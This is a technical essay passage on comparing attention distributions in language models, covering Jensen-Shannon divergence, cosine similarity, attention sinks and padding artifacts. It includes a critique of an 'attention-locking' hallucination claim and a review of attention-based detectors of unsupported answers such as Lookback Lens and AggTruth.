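Cosine similarity also ignores scale. If one head puts 0.4 of its attention on a passage and another puts 0.004 on it, and both divide that attention among the passage's tokens in the same proportions, the cosine similarity over those tokens is exactly 1.

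### How a sink creates agreement

In the passage about the bridge that opened in 1932 and the tunnel that opened in 1923, suppose that two heads distribute their attention over the start marker, "1932" and "1923" as follows:

P = (0.9, 0.1, 0) and Q = (0.9, 0, 0.1)

Apart from the start marker, one head attends only to the bridge's year and the other only to the tunnel's, but their cosine similarity is 0.81/0.82 = 0.988. The midpoint used to compute JSD is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The start marker contributes nothing to JSD because it has the same weight in P, Q and the midpoint. The other two tokens contribute 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.069, a tenth of the maximum. D(P‖Q) is infinite because Q gives zero weight to a token that P attends to.

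Removing the start marker and rescaling the rest turns the distributions into (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the cosine falls to 0 and JSD rises to 0.693. Whether the two heads show nearly perfect agreement or none depends on whether the researcher includes the start marker, which carries almost no meaning.

When both distributions give the sink the same weight s, the full JSD is exactly (1 − s) times the JSD of the rescaled remainder. Cosine similarity has no such simple rule, because it also depends on how thinly each head spreads the rest of its attention. The following values are for two heads that disagree completely about everything except the sink:

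| Weight on the shared sink | JSD | Cosine, rest on one token each | Cosine, rest spread over 100 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| 0.8 | 0.139 | 0.941 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.069 | 0.988 | 0.9999 |

The middle row is close to what Barbero and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 405B. Even with a sink weight of only 0.5, two heads that share only the sink token have a cosine similarity of 0.99 when the rest of their attention is diffuse.

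Sinks can also make two heads look different when they attend to the same year. Let a third head have the distribution R = (0.5, 0.5, 0), which attends to the bridge's year, as P does, but has a smaller sink. The JSD between P and R is 0.102 and the cosine is 0.781. By both measures, P is closer to the head that attends to the wrong year than to R. Without the start marker, P and R are identical.

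As with entropy, removing sinks can exaggerate trivial attention. If two heads put 0.999 on the start marker and the remaining 0.001 on different words, removing the marker raises their JSD from 0.0007 to 0.693. A study that removes sinks should therefore report how much weight remained. Multiplying each weight by the length of the token's value vector and rescaling is an alternative that keeps the start marker but reduces its share in the 12-token bridge example from 59% to 9%. The rescaled weights still don't measure what the rest of the network does with the head's output.

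### The same token or the same fact

Both measures compare the weights of P and Q at each token position, and neither depends on what the tokens mean. If a passage mentions twice that the bridge opened in 1932, and one head attends only to the first "1932" while another attends only to the second, JSD is 0.693 and the cosine is 0. The result is the same if the second head attends only to a paraphrase, the word next to the year, or an unrelated comma.

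Two attention distributions can also be identical when the facts in the passage differ. If someone changes "1932" to "1923" in the passage and a head attends to the year in both versions, JSD is 0 and the cosine is 1, even though only one version supports the answer "1932".

Summing the weights of tokens that state the same fact before comparing the distributions would solve the problem of repeated mentions. Song and colleagues similarly summed attention to image patches with the same label. Grouping tokens can only lower JSD or leave it unchanged. But someone must first decide which tokens state the fact, and that judgement supplies the information about support that the attention weights lack.

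Even without such labels, comparing attention token by token can detect differences that entropy can't. In *VAttnPO*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded where a vision-language model attended in an image while it read the known correct answer. They used this attention as a reference and computed the JSD between it and the model's attention at each token of its own responses. In a pilot study of 200 examples and 1,429 responses, 771 of them correct, attention was farther from the reference on average during wrong responses than during correct ones.

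They then shuffled the reference's attention weights among the image patches, which left its entropy unchanged. The gap between correct and wrong responses almost disappeared, so the signal came from where the model attended rather than how concentrated its attention was. This control shows how much two distributions would agree because of their shapes alone, so it would be useful in any study of attention agreement.

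However, the experiment doesn't show that the reference marks the evidence. Attention at a position depends on the token there, and a correct response probably contains the same answer tokens as the reference. Some of the agreement could therefore come from shared wording, and the gap was largest at the last token of the response. The method also requires the correct answer in advance, which a hallucination detector doesn't have. Zheng and colleagues treat attention as a proxy and say it does not certify correctness.

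### Lining up texts of different lengths

To compare attention across different texts or tokenizers, the researcher has to decide which token positions correspond. Computing JSD between two next-token distributions over the same vocabulary is simpler because it doesn't require this step.

When two distributions differ in length, a common solution is to add zeros to the shorter one. The zeros don't change the formulas, but their placement determines which tokens are compared. If one prompt has an extra word near the beginning, every later token moves by one slot, and two heads that both attend only to "1932" have a JSD of 0.693. Programs that process several texts together often add padding tokens at the front of the shorter ones. Unless the researcher removes them, the start markers end up in different slots. Two heads that each put 0.8 of their attention on the start marker then have a JSD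 of 0.555, even if the rest of their attention is identical.

Length also affects JSD when the slots line up correctly. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, and then evenly over all 200 after a user adds 100 more, the JSD between the two distributions is 0.216.

In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026) handled unequal contexts by dropping the positions that only one model could see. They trained a "student" copy of a language model on mathematics problems, partly by making its attention resemble that of a "teacher" copy that could also read a verified solution. They removed the solution tokens from the teacher's attention and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. This preserves the ratios between those weights but discards how much attention those tokens received in total. If the teacher had put 0.95 of its attention on the solution, rescaling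 would multiply the remaining weights by 20, and the comparison would be based on only 5% of the teacher's attention.

KL divergence can also be used once both distributions cover the same positions. Arib and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with different divergences and got an average accuracy of 32.85% with JSD, 32.36% with one direction of KL and 31.73% with the other, a difference of about one percentage point at most.

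Tokenizers cause a similar alignment problem. Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?*, compared the attention of a sentiment classifier with the time people spent looking at each word. They chose not to use BERT because it splits words into several tokens and so doesn't give one weight per word. Adding up the weights of a word's tokens is a simple fix, and it also allows comparisons between models with different tokenizers.

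### Averaging heads and flattening maps

Researchers often average attention over heads to get one distribution per position. Averaging before computing the JSD can hide changes in individual heads, because the JSD between two averages is never larger than the average of the head-by-head JSDs. Suppose that in one text head A attends only to the start marker and head B only to "1932", and in another text they swap. Each head's JSD between the two texts is 0.693, the maximum, but the averaged distributions are identical, so their JSD is 0. Averaging first is reasonable if only the layer's overall attention matters.

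Averaging the heads first can raise or lower cosine similarity. In the example above, it rises from 0 to 1. It falls if head A spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens in both texts while head B moves all its weight from one token to another. The average of the two heads' cosines is then 0.5, but the cosine of the averaged distributions is only about 0.03, because head B's large weights dominate the calculation.

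Attention can be rescaled before or after averaging over heads, and the order affects how much influence each head has. Arib and colleagues average over all heads in the final layer before comparing. Zheng and colleagues also average first, and then rescale so that attention to the image sums to 1. With this order, a head that puts 0.5 of its attention on the image has 50 times as much influence as one that puts 0.01 there. Rescaling each head first would give them equal influence.

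A whole attention map can also be turned into one long vector by placing its rows end to end. Dividing this vector by the number of rows makes it sum to 1, and the JSD between two such vectors is exactly the average of the row-by-row JSDs. Every row therefore counts equally, including the first, which is always identical in both maps because the first token can attend only to itself. If two maps of a 1,000-token text differ only in the last row, where the model begins its answer, their JSD is at most 0.0007, even if they disagree completely in that row. With complete disagreement, their cosine similarity is about 0.999 if all rows have similar sums of squares. Otherwise, rows with concentrated attention affect the cosine most, and these often include the rows with the strongest sinks.

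For questions about grounding, it makes more sense to compare each head separately at the positions where the model produces the answer, and to average the results afterwards if a single number is needed.

### When only the discarded weight matters

One kind of comparison has an exact solution. Sparse attention saves computation by letting each token attend to only some of the earlier tokens. Fan and Tan (2026), in *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention*, compared a full attention distribution P with a version Q that keeps a subset of the tokens and rescales their weights to sum to 1. If α is the total weight of the discarded tokens, then

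JSD(P, Q) = ln 2 + ½(1 − α) ln(1 − α) − ½(2 − α) ln(2 − α)

For every remaining token, pⱼ = (1 − α)qⱼ, so the ratio of pⱼ to the midpoint is 2(1 − α)/(2 − α), and the ratio of qⱼ to the midpoint is 2/(2 − α). For every discarded token, pⱼ is twice the midpoint. The logarithms of these ratios are therefore constant within each group, so the result depends only on each group's total weight.

JSD rises from 0 at α = 0 to 0.075 at α = 0.2, 0.216 at α = 0.5, 0.526 at α = 0.9, and 0.693 at α = 1. Fan and Tan checked the formula on about 270,000 attention distributions from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found a maximum deviation of 0.00000015, which they attribute to rounding. The formula holds for any probability distribution, so the check confirms the calculation but adds no information about attention.

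They measured α in trained models on texts of 1,024 tokens. Keeping only the 32 tokens with the most attention discarded 20% of the attention weight on average, compared with 63% for a window of 32 tokens and 97% for 32 random tokens. The 32 most attended tokens, about 3% of the text, therefore held 80% of the attention on average.

The average JSD for the window was 0.345, whereas the formula gives 0.294 for α = 0.63. These figures are compatible because putting an average α into the formula usually underestimates the average JSD. The curve gets steeper as α grows, so heads that lose most of their weight raise the average JSD by more than heads that lose little reduce it.

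For grounding, it matters which tokens are removed, but the JSD formula does not take this into account. In the 12-token bridge example, discarding "1932" removes 0.216 of the weight and gives a JSD of 0.081. Keeping only the start marker and "1932" removes 0.195 and gives 0.073. The two JSD values are almost equal, although only the first cut stops the head from attending to the answer.

Unlike JSD, cosine similarity depends on how the discarded weight was distributed. It equals the square root of the remaining tokens' share of Σ pⱼ². If a head puts half its weight on the start marker and spreads the other half over 1,000 tokens, discarding the 1,000 tokens gives a cosine of 0.9995, while discarding the start marker gives 0.03. JSD is 0.216 in both cases. Cosine similarity can therefore make a cut that deletes the entire passage look harmless, as long as the sink remains.

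### Other ways to compare attention

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |pⱼ − qⱼ|. It is easier to interpret than JSD because it equals the share of the weight that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For P and Q in the three-token example, total variation is 0.1 and JSD is 0.069. *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions* (Corander, Remes and Koski, 2021) bounds JSD from above and below using the square of total variation. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a Refined Bound* (2014) shows that pairs of distributions over only two or three elements attain the tightest bounds for several symmetric divergences.

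With a total variation of 0.1, JSD can range from 0.005 to 0.069. It reaches the upper bound when the weight moves between tokens that only one distribution attends to, as with P and Q, and the lower bound for (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55). JSD is thus more sensitive to a head attending to a new token than to a head adjusting its weights on tokens it already attends to.

Spearman rank correlation, which Zhao and colleagues used alongside JSD, compares only the order of the tokens from most to least attended. This reduces the influence of a sink, which counts as one rank however much attention it gets. But in a long text, most ranks belong to tokens with almost no weight. Swapping the weights of the most and least attended of 1,000 tokens still leaves a correlation of 0.988, even if the top token had 90% of the attention.

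Wasserstein-1 distance accounts for how far weight must move to turn one distribution into the other. It multiplies each amount of weight by the distance it moves and takes the smallest possible total. This suits data where the distance between slots is meaningful. *OmniGround* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train models to locate events in videos with sound. If a predicted interval and the true one don't overlap, JSD is 0.693 whether the prediction is off by a second or a minute, while the Wasserstein distance shrinks as the prediction gets closer. The paper also converted the intervals to bell curves, so that the divergence varies with the size of the error instead of reaching a fixed maximum.

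In their tests, a time interval read from the model's attention matched the true event better than the times the model stated in 58% to 78% of untied cases, depending on the model and dataset. Attention over time can evidently contain information about when an event happens that the output lacks. However, the stated times were a weak baseline, overlapping the true interval by at most 21% on average.

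Position in a text is a less reliable guide to meaning than time in a video. In "The bridge opened in 1932 and the tunnel in 1923", the correct year for the bridge is five tokens from the wrong one, while a paraphrase of the correct fact may be hundreds of tokens away. Wasserstein distance over token positions would therefore be larger if attention moved from the correct year to the paraphrase than if it moved to the wrong year.

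The table below shows each measure for the three-token example. Cosine similarity and rank correlation are higher for more similar distributions, and the other measures are lower. When the start marker is present, only rank correlation shows P as more similar to R, which attends to the same year, than to Q.

| Measure | P and Q: same sink, different years | P and R: same year, different sinks | P and Q without the start marker | What it mainly responds to |
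|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSD (nats) | 0.069 | 0.102 | 0.693 | Weight on tokens that only one distribution attends to |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.263 | 0.319 | 0.833 | The same as JSD, with small differences enlarged |
| Cosine similarity | 0.988 | 0.781 | 0 | The largest weights, often the sink |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | The amount of weight that moves |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.5 | 0.87 | −1 | The order of all tokens, including those with almost no weight |
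| Wasserstein-1, in token slots | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | The amount of weight that moves and how far |

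## A case study: Jensen-Shannon values that settle at 0.69 as context grows

In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) used JSD to track how a language model's attention changes as text is added to its prompt. They report that JSD settles near 0.69 and that errors become hard to correct beyond that point. However, 0.69 is almost exactly ln 2, the maximum JSD in natural-log units, and comparing a short prompt with a much longer one can produce this value whatever the added text contains.

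### The experiment and the claim

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote short snippets for each question, and people checked and edited them. In the relevant track, the snippets were mostly accurate but included a few subtly false statements. The paper describes the irrelevant track both as misleading text designed to cause errors and as true information unrelated to the question. Six open-weight models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, answered each question again after each of 15 rounds of added text.

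Four measures compare the model's internal state in each round with its state when it read the question alone. One is the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between hidden states, typically those of the last token in the final layer. The other three use attention: the change in entropy, the JSD, and the Spearman rank correlation.

The share of answers flagged as hallucinations was high from the start. In the irrelevant track, Qwen2.5-7B's share rose from 94% in round 1 to 100% by round 5. In the relevant track, Llama3.2-1B's share rose from about 78% to about 90% over the 15 rounds. For Llama3-8B, JSD rose from 0.6754 in round 1 to 0.6913 in round 15, while the Spearman correlation approached 0.

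Wei and colleagues call JSD near 0.69 with Spearman near 0 "attention-locking". They say the added text redirects the model's attention until it settles into a new pattern, after which hallucinations become entrenched and hard to correct. If that were right, a developer could monitor attention and intervene before it settles.

Parts of this account are plausible. Added text can change answers, and the hidden-state measure avoids the problem of unequal lengths because a hidden state has the same number of entries whatever the length of the prompt. A large cosine distance shows that the extra text changed the model's internal state, but not that it moved that state towards an error.

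The claim that 0.69 marks a threshold is harder to defend, because every model was already close to it after one snippet. In round 1, JSD was between 0.674 and 0.679 for all six models in both tracks, about 97% of the maximum. By round 15 it was between 0.6912 and 0.6916. JSD was also almost the same in the two tracks, even though the irrelevant track had more flagged answers.

The paper gives the range of JSD as 0 to 1, which is correct for base-2 logarithms and makes 0.69 look like a plateau well below the maximum. With natural logarithms, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69. Six models converging on that value would be a strange coincidence if it were not the maximum. The values could be Jensen-Shannon distances, but the paper's formula is for the divergence.

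### How far length alone can push the measures

To compare distributions of different lengths, Wei and colleagues padded the shorter one with a tiny constant, typically 10⁻¹², and rescaled the result. The padding has almost no weight, so any attention to positions past the end of the shorter prompt counts as disagreement.

Uniform attention shows how large this effect is. Suppose the question has n tokens and the full prompt has N, and let r = n/N. With uniform attention, the long distribution puts a share r of its weight on the first n slots, and keeping only those slots and rescaling their weights gives the short distribution. The formula that Fan and Tan derived for truncated attention therefore applies, with 1 − r as the discarded weight:

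JSD = ln 2 − ½[(1 + r) ln(1 + r) − r ln r]

The formula also holds for uneven attention if the long distribution divides its weight among the first n slots in the same proportions as the short one. r is then the share of attention on those slots instead of the ratio of lengths. If the proportions differ, JSD is higher.

Padding also limits the rank correlation. Nearly all the slots in the padded distribution have the same value, and standard software gives tied values their average rank, so the correlation with a distribution that has no ties can't exceed √[1 − (1 − r)³], where r is again the ratio of lengths.

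| Question length ÷ prompt length | JSD, uniform attention | Highest possible Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.665 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 0.689 | 0.05 |

A longer prompt raises JSD towards 0.693 and forces the rank correlation towards 0, so both signs of attention-locking can appear without any change in how the model processes the question. Entropy has a similar problem because it tends to grow with text length.

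Uniform attention doesn't reproduce the published numbers at realistic prompt lengths, though. A JSD of 0.6754 requires r to be about 0.0058, and 0.6913 requires about 0.0004. With a 15-token question, the prompt would have to be roughly 2,600 tokens long after one snippet and 36,000 after fifteen.

Attention sinks make these values even harder to explain. Gu and colleagues found that nearly all heads in Llama-3-8B put more than 30% of their attention on the first token on average. If two distributions both put at least 30% on the same slot, their JSD can't exceed 0.485. A JSD of 0.6754 means the two distributions overlap by at most 2.6%. Probably either the start markers didn't line up in the comparison or the attention came from unusual heads. The paper that reports the 0.6754 value doesn't state which layer or heads it used.

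One possible explanation is that the calculation flattened whole attention maps into long lists before padding them. Every row of a map begins with attention to the start marker. In the flattened map of a 15-token question, the second row begins at slot 16, but in that of a 100-token prompt it begins at slot 101, so most of the sinks would fall in different slots. The first slot would still match, because the first token can attend only to itself. That slot holds 1/15 of the total weight in the short map and 1/100 in the long one. If nothing else overlapped, JSD would be 0.678, or 0.691 with a 1,600-token prompt. These values depend only on the number of tokens, and they fall within the published ranges for rounds 1 and 15.

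Flattening could also explain why some models have matching Spearman correlations. In the paper's table of drift measures, the correlations for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are identical to four decimal places, as are those for the two Llama models. The two Falcon models differ in only one entry. Models with different parameters should not have identical attention, but the models in each pair use the same tokenizer, so they split a prompt into the same number of tokens.

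The early rows of a flattened map line up with the short map and consist almost entirely of zeros from the causal mask. The ranks of these entries depend mainly on the number of tokens, so models with the same tokenizer would get nearly the same correlation. The correlation would also shrink roughly in inverse proportion to prompt length. The published values fit this pattern, because the reciprocal of their absolute value rises by a nearly constant amount each round.

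The paper doesn't mention flattening, so this is only a guess about the calculation. An error in the table could also have produced the identical correlations. Either way, they are a reason to doubt that these numbers measure how each model responded to the added text.

### What the hallucination labels measured

Even a valid attention measure can be linked to errors only if the errors are labeled reliably. Three automatic detectors checked each answer. The first flagged answers with low similarity to the reference answer, measured by BERTScore, which compares texts using a neural network's word representations. The second flagged names, numbers or technical terms that were missing from the references. The third used a language-inference model to flag answers that didn't follow from any reference.

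An answer counted as a hallucination if any of the three detectors flagged it. This rule increases false alarms, although Wei and colleagues call it a consensus framework and expect it to reduce them. If each detector wrongly flagged 20% of good answers independently, the rule would wrongly flag 49%. An answer that adds a correct date can count as a hallucination just because no reference contains the date.

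The labels also reflect whether an answer agrees with the TruthfulQA references, not whether the prompt supports it. An answer that repeats a false statement from a relevant snippet can count as a hallucination even though the prompt supports it, so the experiment can't distinguish ungrounded answers from grounded but false ones.

Some of the published scores make it unclear whether the detectors evaluated only the answers. From round 7 onwards, the average BERTScore was the same for all six models, 0.8228 in the relevant track and 0.8119 in the irrelevant one. Six models giving different answers in different rounds would be very unlikely to produce identical averages. ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping word sequences, kept falling. For Qwen2.5-1.5B in the relevant track, it halved from 0.0318 in round 7 to 0.0158 in round 15, while the added text roughly doubled.

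Both patterns would occur if the scored text included the prompt as well as the answer. Models commonly used for BERTScore accept only about 512 tokens, so once the snippets filled that space, the score would stop changing and be the same for every model tested. ROUGE-L would keep falling because the scored text kept getting longer. The entity detector would flag names in the irrelevant snippets even if the model answered correctly, which could explain why that track reached 100%. The tables don't contain enough information to confirm this explanation, but if it is right, the hallucination rate and JSD both rose as the prompt got longer, and their association is weak evidence about the model's answers.

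Other entries are also reasons for caution. The rows for Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are identical in rounds 7 and 15. According to the text, Llama3-8B's rate in the relevant track rose from about 90% to 94%, but in the table it is 90% in both the first and last rounds. All the answer-level rates are multiples of 2%, which fits a sample of 50 questions better than the full 817. With 50 questions, Llama3.2-1B's rise from 78% to 90% would be six answers, and a rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

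The claim that errors resist correction has the least support. The paper reports a correlation of about −0.66 for "correctability" but doesn't define the term or describe any attempt to correct an answer. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) provides better evidence for the general idea. It intervened on a model's internal states during text generation. At layer 20, interventions meant to correct a hallucination succeeded at most 29.2% of the time, compared with a baseline of 10.4%, while interventions meant to turn a correct answer into a hallucination succeeded 58% to 67% of the time. Wrong answers may therefore be harder to reverse than right ones, but the experiment did not use the JSD between attention distributions and does not support a threshold at 0.69.

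The book-chapter version of the paper, *Shadows in the Attention* (2026), keeps the attention-locking claim in its abstract. There seems to be no published reply or replication. The objections here are based on the formulas and the published tables, so a new analysis of the raw attention data could still find a real effect.

### Testing the claim with neutral text

Added text can cause errors in several ways, so an experiment needs to separate them. False statements can mislead a model, and *Llama See, Llama Do* found that models also assign higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. The effect was larger for counterfactual prompts than for factual ones, so both the presence of a word and the meaning of the text affect the probabilities.

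Length itself may also matter. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) extended multiple-choice questions to 30,000 tokens with unrelated essays. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the relevant text and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 problems, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when they used blank spaces as filler, and when they masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it. They concluded that length alone can hurt performance. If so, errors could increase along with JSD even if none of the added text were misleading.

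In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes this conclusion for retrieval. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters for the code. The surrounding text was either neutral, such as random words or one repeated sentence, or made up of similar statements about secret codes, some of which gave a different code for the same key. Liu kept the length of the text and the position of the correct sentence the same.

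Accuracy fell mainly because of statements that gave the same key a different code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was 96% to 100% accurate with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, but only 11% to 21% accurate with competing statements at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Four of the five models lost almost no accuracy with neutral text at the lengths tested, while OLMo-2-1B fell to 91% at 2,048 tokens. In shorter contexts without conflicting codes, accuracy was 97% to 100%.

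Liu also found that masking is a poor way to isolate the effect of length. Masking neutral filler at 32,000 tokens reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler visible did not reduce it. Masking leaves a long gap between visible positions, which models don't encounter in training. On multiple-choice questions at 4,096 tokens, the same model's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 36.0% with blank spaces and to 57.5% with neutral text. Most of Liu's evidence comes from one artificial retrieval task, so length could still impair reasoning in other tasks.

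Liu's attention measure avoids the padding problem by tracking the relevant tokens wherever they are in the prompt. For each model and setup, it takes the eight heads that attend most to the correct sentence in the short prompt, then measures how much attention they give the same sentence in the long one. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the correct answer lost, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. But among contexts without a conflicting statement, the attention measure explained only 2% to 10%. Liu did not change the attention, so the results don't show that losing attention caused the errors.

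A similar experiment could test attention-locking. Researchers would present each question with relevant snippets, irrelevant snippets and neutral text in separate prompts, keeping the number of added tokens the same. They would match each question token across the prompts and compare each head's attention at the point where the answer begins. They would also combine all attention to the added text into a single entry, so the distributions would not need padding. If the added text took half of a head's attention and left the proportions among the original tokens unchanged, JSD would be 0.216 regardless of the text's length.

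If neutral text produced the same JSD as misleading text without increasing errors, JSD would not be a sign of hallucination. The claim would gain support if misleading text produced a higher JSD at equal length and the difference predicted which questions the model got wrong. To test resistance to correction, researchers would also need to add the same correct statement to prompts of equal length with low and high JSD, then count how many wrong answers the model corrects.

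## Detecting unsupported answers when a passage is supplied

When a prompt contains a passage, researchers can measure how much attention each head gives the passage compared with the question or the answer so far. Several detectors are based on the assumption that a model gives the passage less attention when it writes something the passage doesn't support. Studies of these detectors come closer to testing factual grounding than studies of general-knowledge questions do, because their labels depend on what the passage says.

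### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, studied contextual hallucinations, in which the prompt contains the correct facts but the model's output departs from them. Their detector compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer written so far. Suppose the prompt has N tokens and the model has written n tokens of its answer. For each head:

- C is the total attention to the prompt divided by N.
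- W is the total attention to the answer so far divided by n.
- The lookback ratio is C / (C + W).

Uniform attention gives a ratio of 0.5 at any length, but with other patterns the ratio can change a lot just because the answer gets longer. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a 1,000-token prompt and 0.1 on 20 answer tokens, C is 0.0009 and W is 0.005, so the ratio is 0.15. If the answer then grows to 100 tokens and the split stays the same, the ratio rises to 0.47.

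The prompt also includes the question, any instructions and the start marker. If half of a head's attention shifts from the passage to the start marker, its lookback ratio stays the same.

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each answer token has 1,024 ratios. The detector averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text and feeds the averages into a logistic regression, which predicts whether the stretch is factual. The regression learns from labelled examples whether a high ratio in a particular head makes the stretch more or less likely to be factual.

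*LEMON* (2026) explains that the attention that produces a token comes from the position before it. After "The bridge opened in", the attention is the same whether the model then picks "1932" or "1923", because the model computes attention before picking a token. For this reason, Chuang and colleagues use their detector to choose between chunks of several tokens rather than between single tokens. *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) proposes describing each token by the attention one step later, when the model has read that token.

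### The 2024 results

Llama-2-7B-chat wrote 1,000 summaries of CNN/DM news articles and answered 2,655 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Each question came with three documents, and the middle one contained the answer. GPT-4o marked the parts of each output that the documents didn't support. It judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers to be correct.

The same model wrote the supported and the unsupported text, so a difference in authorship can't explain the results. Chuang and colleagues decided against using HaluEval because a classifier trained on it might learn to recognize who wrote an answer.

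They trained detectors on one task and tested them on the other, with these AUROCs:

| Detector | Marked spans, questions → summaries | Marked spans, summaries → questions | 8-token windows, questions → summaries | 8-token windows, summaries → questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.577 | 0.588 |
| Ready-made entailment model | 0.766 | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.618 |

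The entailment model uses only the text to predict whether one passage follows from another. The columns for marked spans use GPT-4o's boundaries between supported and unsupported text, which aren't available while a model is writing. The windows that slide along the answer are more realistic. A window counts as hallucinated if it contains any unsupported token.

The lookback scores fall by 0.16 to 0.19 when fixed windows replace the marked spans, partly because many windows mix supported and unsupported words. The marked spans may also have made the task too easy. An unsupported span was the phrase that GPT-4o marked, while a supported span was everything before the first marked phrase, everything after the last one, or an entire correct answer. Supported spans were probably longer on average, and averaging over more tokens produces steadier ratios. Fixed windows remove this difference in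 length.

In the regression, more attention to the prompt indicated supported text for heads with positive coefficients and hallucination for heads with negative coefficients. With marked spans, the 100 heads with the largest coefficients in absolute value gave 0.828 and 0.811 on the two transfers. The 100 heads with the most positive coefficients gave 0.754 and 0.744, and the 100 with the most negative gave 0.744 and 0.730. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the heads with negative coefficients keep the answer consistent with itself, but they didn't test this.

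Predictive information was spread over many heads in this model. In Llama-3.1-70B, however, *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) found that lookback ratios in a small subset of heads separated the two classes well, while most heads gave only weak signals.

Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to guide generation. The model sampled eight possible continuations of eight tokens each, kept the one with the highest score, and repeated. On XSum, another news summarization dataset, GPT-4o judged 58.6% of the summaries correct, up from 49.0%. Detectors based on hidden states produced no improvement there, so sampling extra candidates wasn't enough by itself. The procedure selects text without changing attention, so the improvement doesn't show that attention to the prompt causes accurate summaries. GPT-4o provided both the training labels and the final grades, so the detector may have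 learned some of GPT-4o's errors.

### Weaker transfer in later tests

Matys and colleagues tested both the published Lookback Lens classifiers and a version they retrained with their own prompts. They compared these with AggTruth Sum, which adds up each head's attention to the passage alone. All the AUROCs below are for Llama-2-7B-chat with eight-token windows:

| Trained on | Tested on | Original report | Published classifier | Retrained | AggTruth Sum |
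|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | HotpotQA | | 0.554 | 0.752 | 0.723 |
| Natural Questions | XSum | | 0.666 | 0.643 | 0.670 |
| Natural Questions | CNN/DM | 0.661 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.710 |
| CNN/DM | XSum | | 0.722 | 0.700 | 0.706 |
| CNN/DM | HotpotQA | | 0.506 | 0.523 | 0.724 |
| CNN/DM | Natural Questions | 0.660 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.660 |

A detector trained on questions performed roughly as well on summaries, but one trained on summaries did almost no better than guessing on questions, even after retraining. Matys and colleagues suggest that the ratio is sensitive to changes in the prompt because it includes the instructions and the question as well as the passage.

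The comparison somewhat favours AggTruth, because its reported scores use the set of heads that did best on the test data. With every head included and training on Natural Questions, the sum scored only 0.582 on XSum, below the retrained Lookback Lens. The choice of heads is a weaker explanation for the failure on questions, because the sum with every head still scored 0.722 on HotpotQA and 0.660 on Natural Questions after training on summaries.

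Lookback Lens also did poorly in *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), which used it to label individual tokens in the output of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its best F1 score was 20.5 out of 100, and its scores on summaries and descriptions of data were close to zero. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that were hallucinated with the share of hallucinated tokens that were flagged. Because hallucinated tokens were rare, the classifier learned to label almost everything as supported. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the cut-off, so this result may partly reflect a badly chosen cut-off rather than uninformative ratios.

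The choice of dataset also affects these scores. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on HaluBench, where the task is to predict whether a supplied passage supports an answer. On the unfiltered dataset, a classifier using only the frequencies of words in the answer, without the passage, reached an AUROC of 0.84. High scores on that dataset could therefore come from the answers' wording alone, and the researchers filtered it before their main experiments.

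### Four measures on the same answers

AggTruth is useful beyond this comparison because it applies four measures to the same answers. Each describes how one head attends to the passage while the model writes:

- **Sum** is the head's total attention to the passage.
- **Cosine similarity** compares the head's passage weights with those of every other head in the layer, then averages the results.
- **Entropy** measures how spread out the head's attention is over the passage.
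- **Jensen-Shannon distance** measures how far the head's distribution is from the average distribution of its layer.

The last two measures require weights that sum to 1. Instead of rescaling the passage weights, Matys and colleagues add an extra entry for all the attention outside the passage. This preserves how much attention the passage receives, but makes both measures depend heavily on that amount.

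If every head in a layer puts the same share of its attention on the passage, the Jensen-Shannon distance is proportional to the square root of that share. Reducing the share from 0.2 to 0.05 halves the distance, even if each head divides its attention within the passage exactly as before. For a head that spreads its share evenly over 100 passage tokens, the same reduction lowers entropy from 1.42 to 0.43 nats. Low entropy can therefore mean that a head puts little attention on the passage, whereas other studies interpret it as attention focused on evidence. Cosine similarity is the only one of the four measures that doesn't depend on the share, because it isn't affected by scale.

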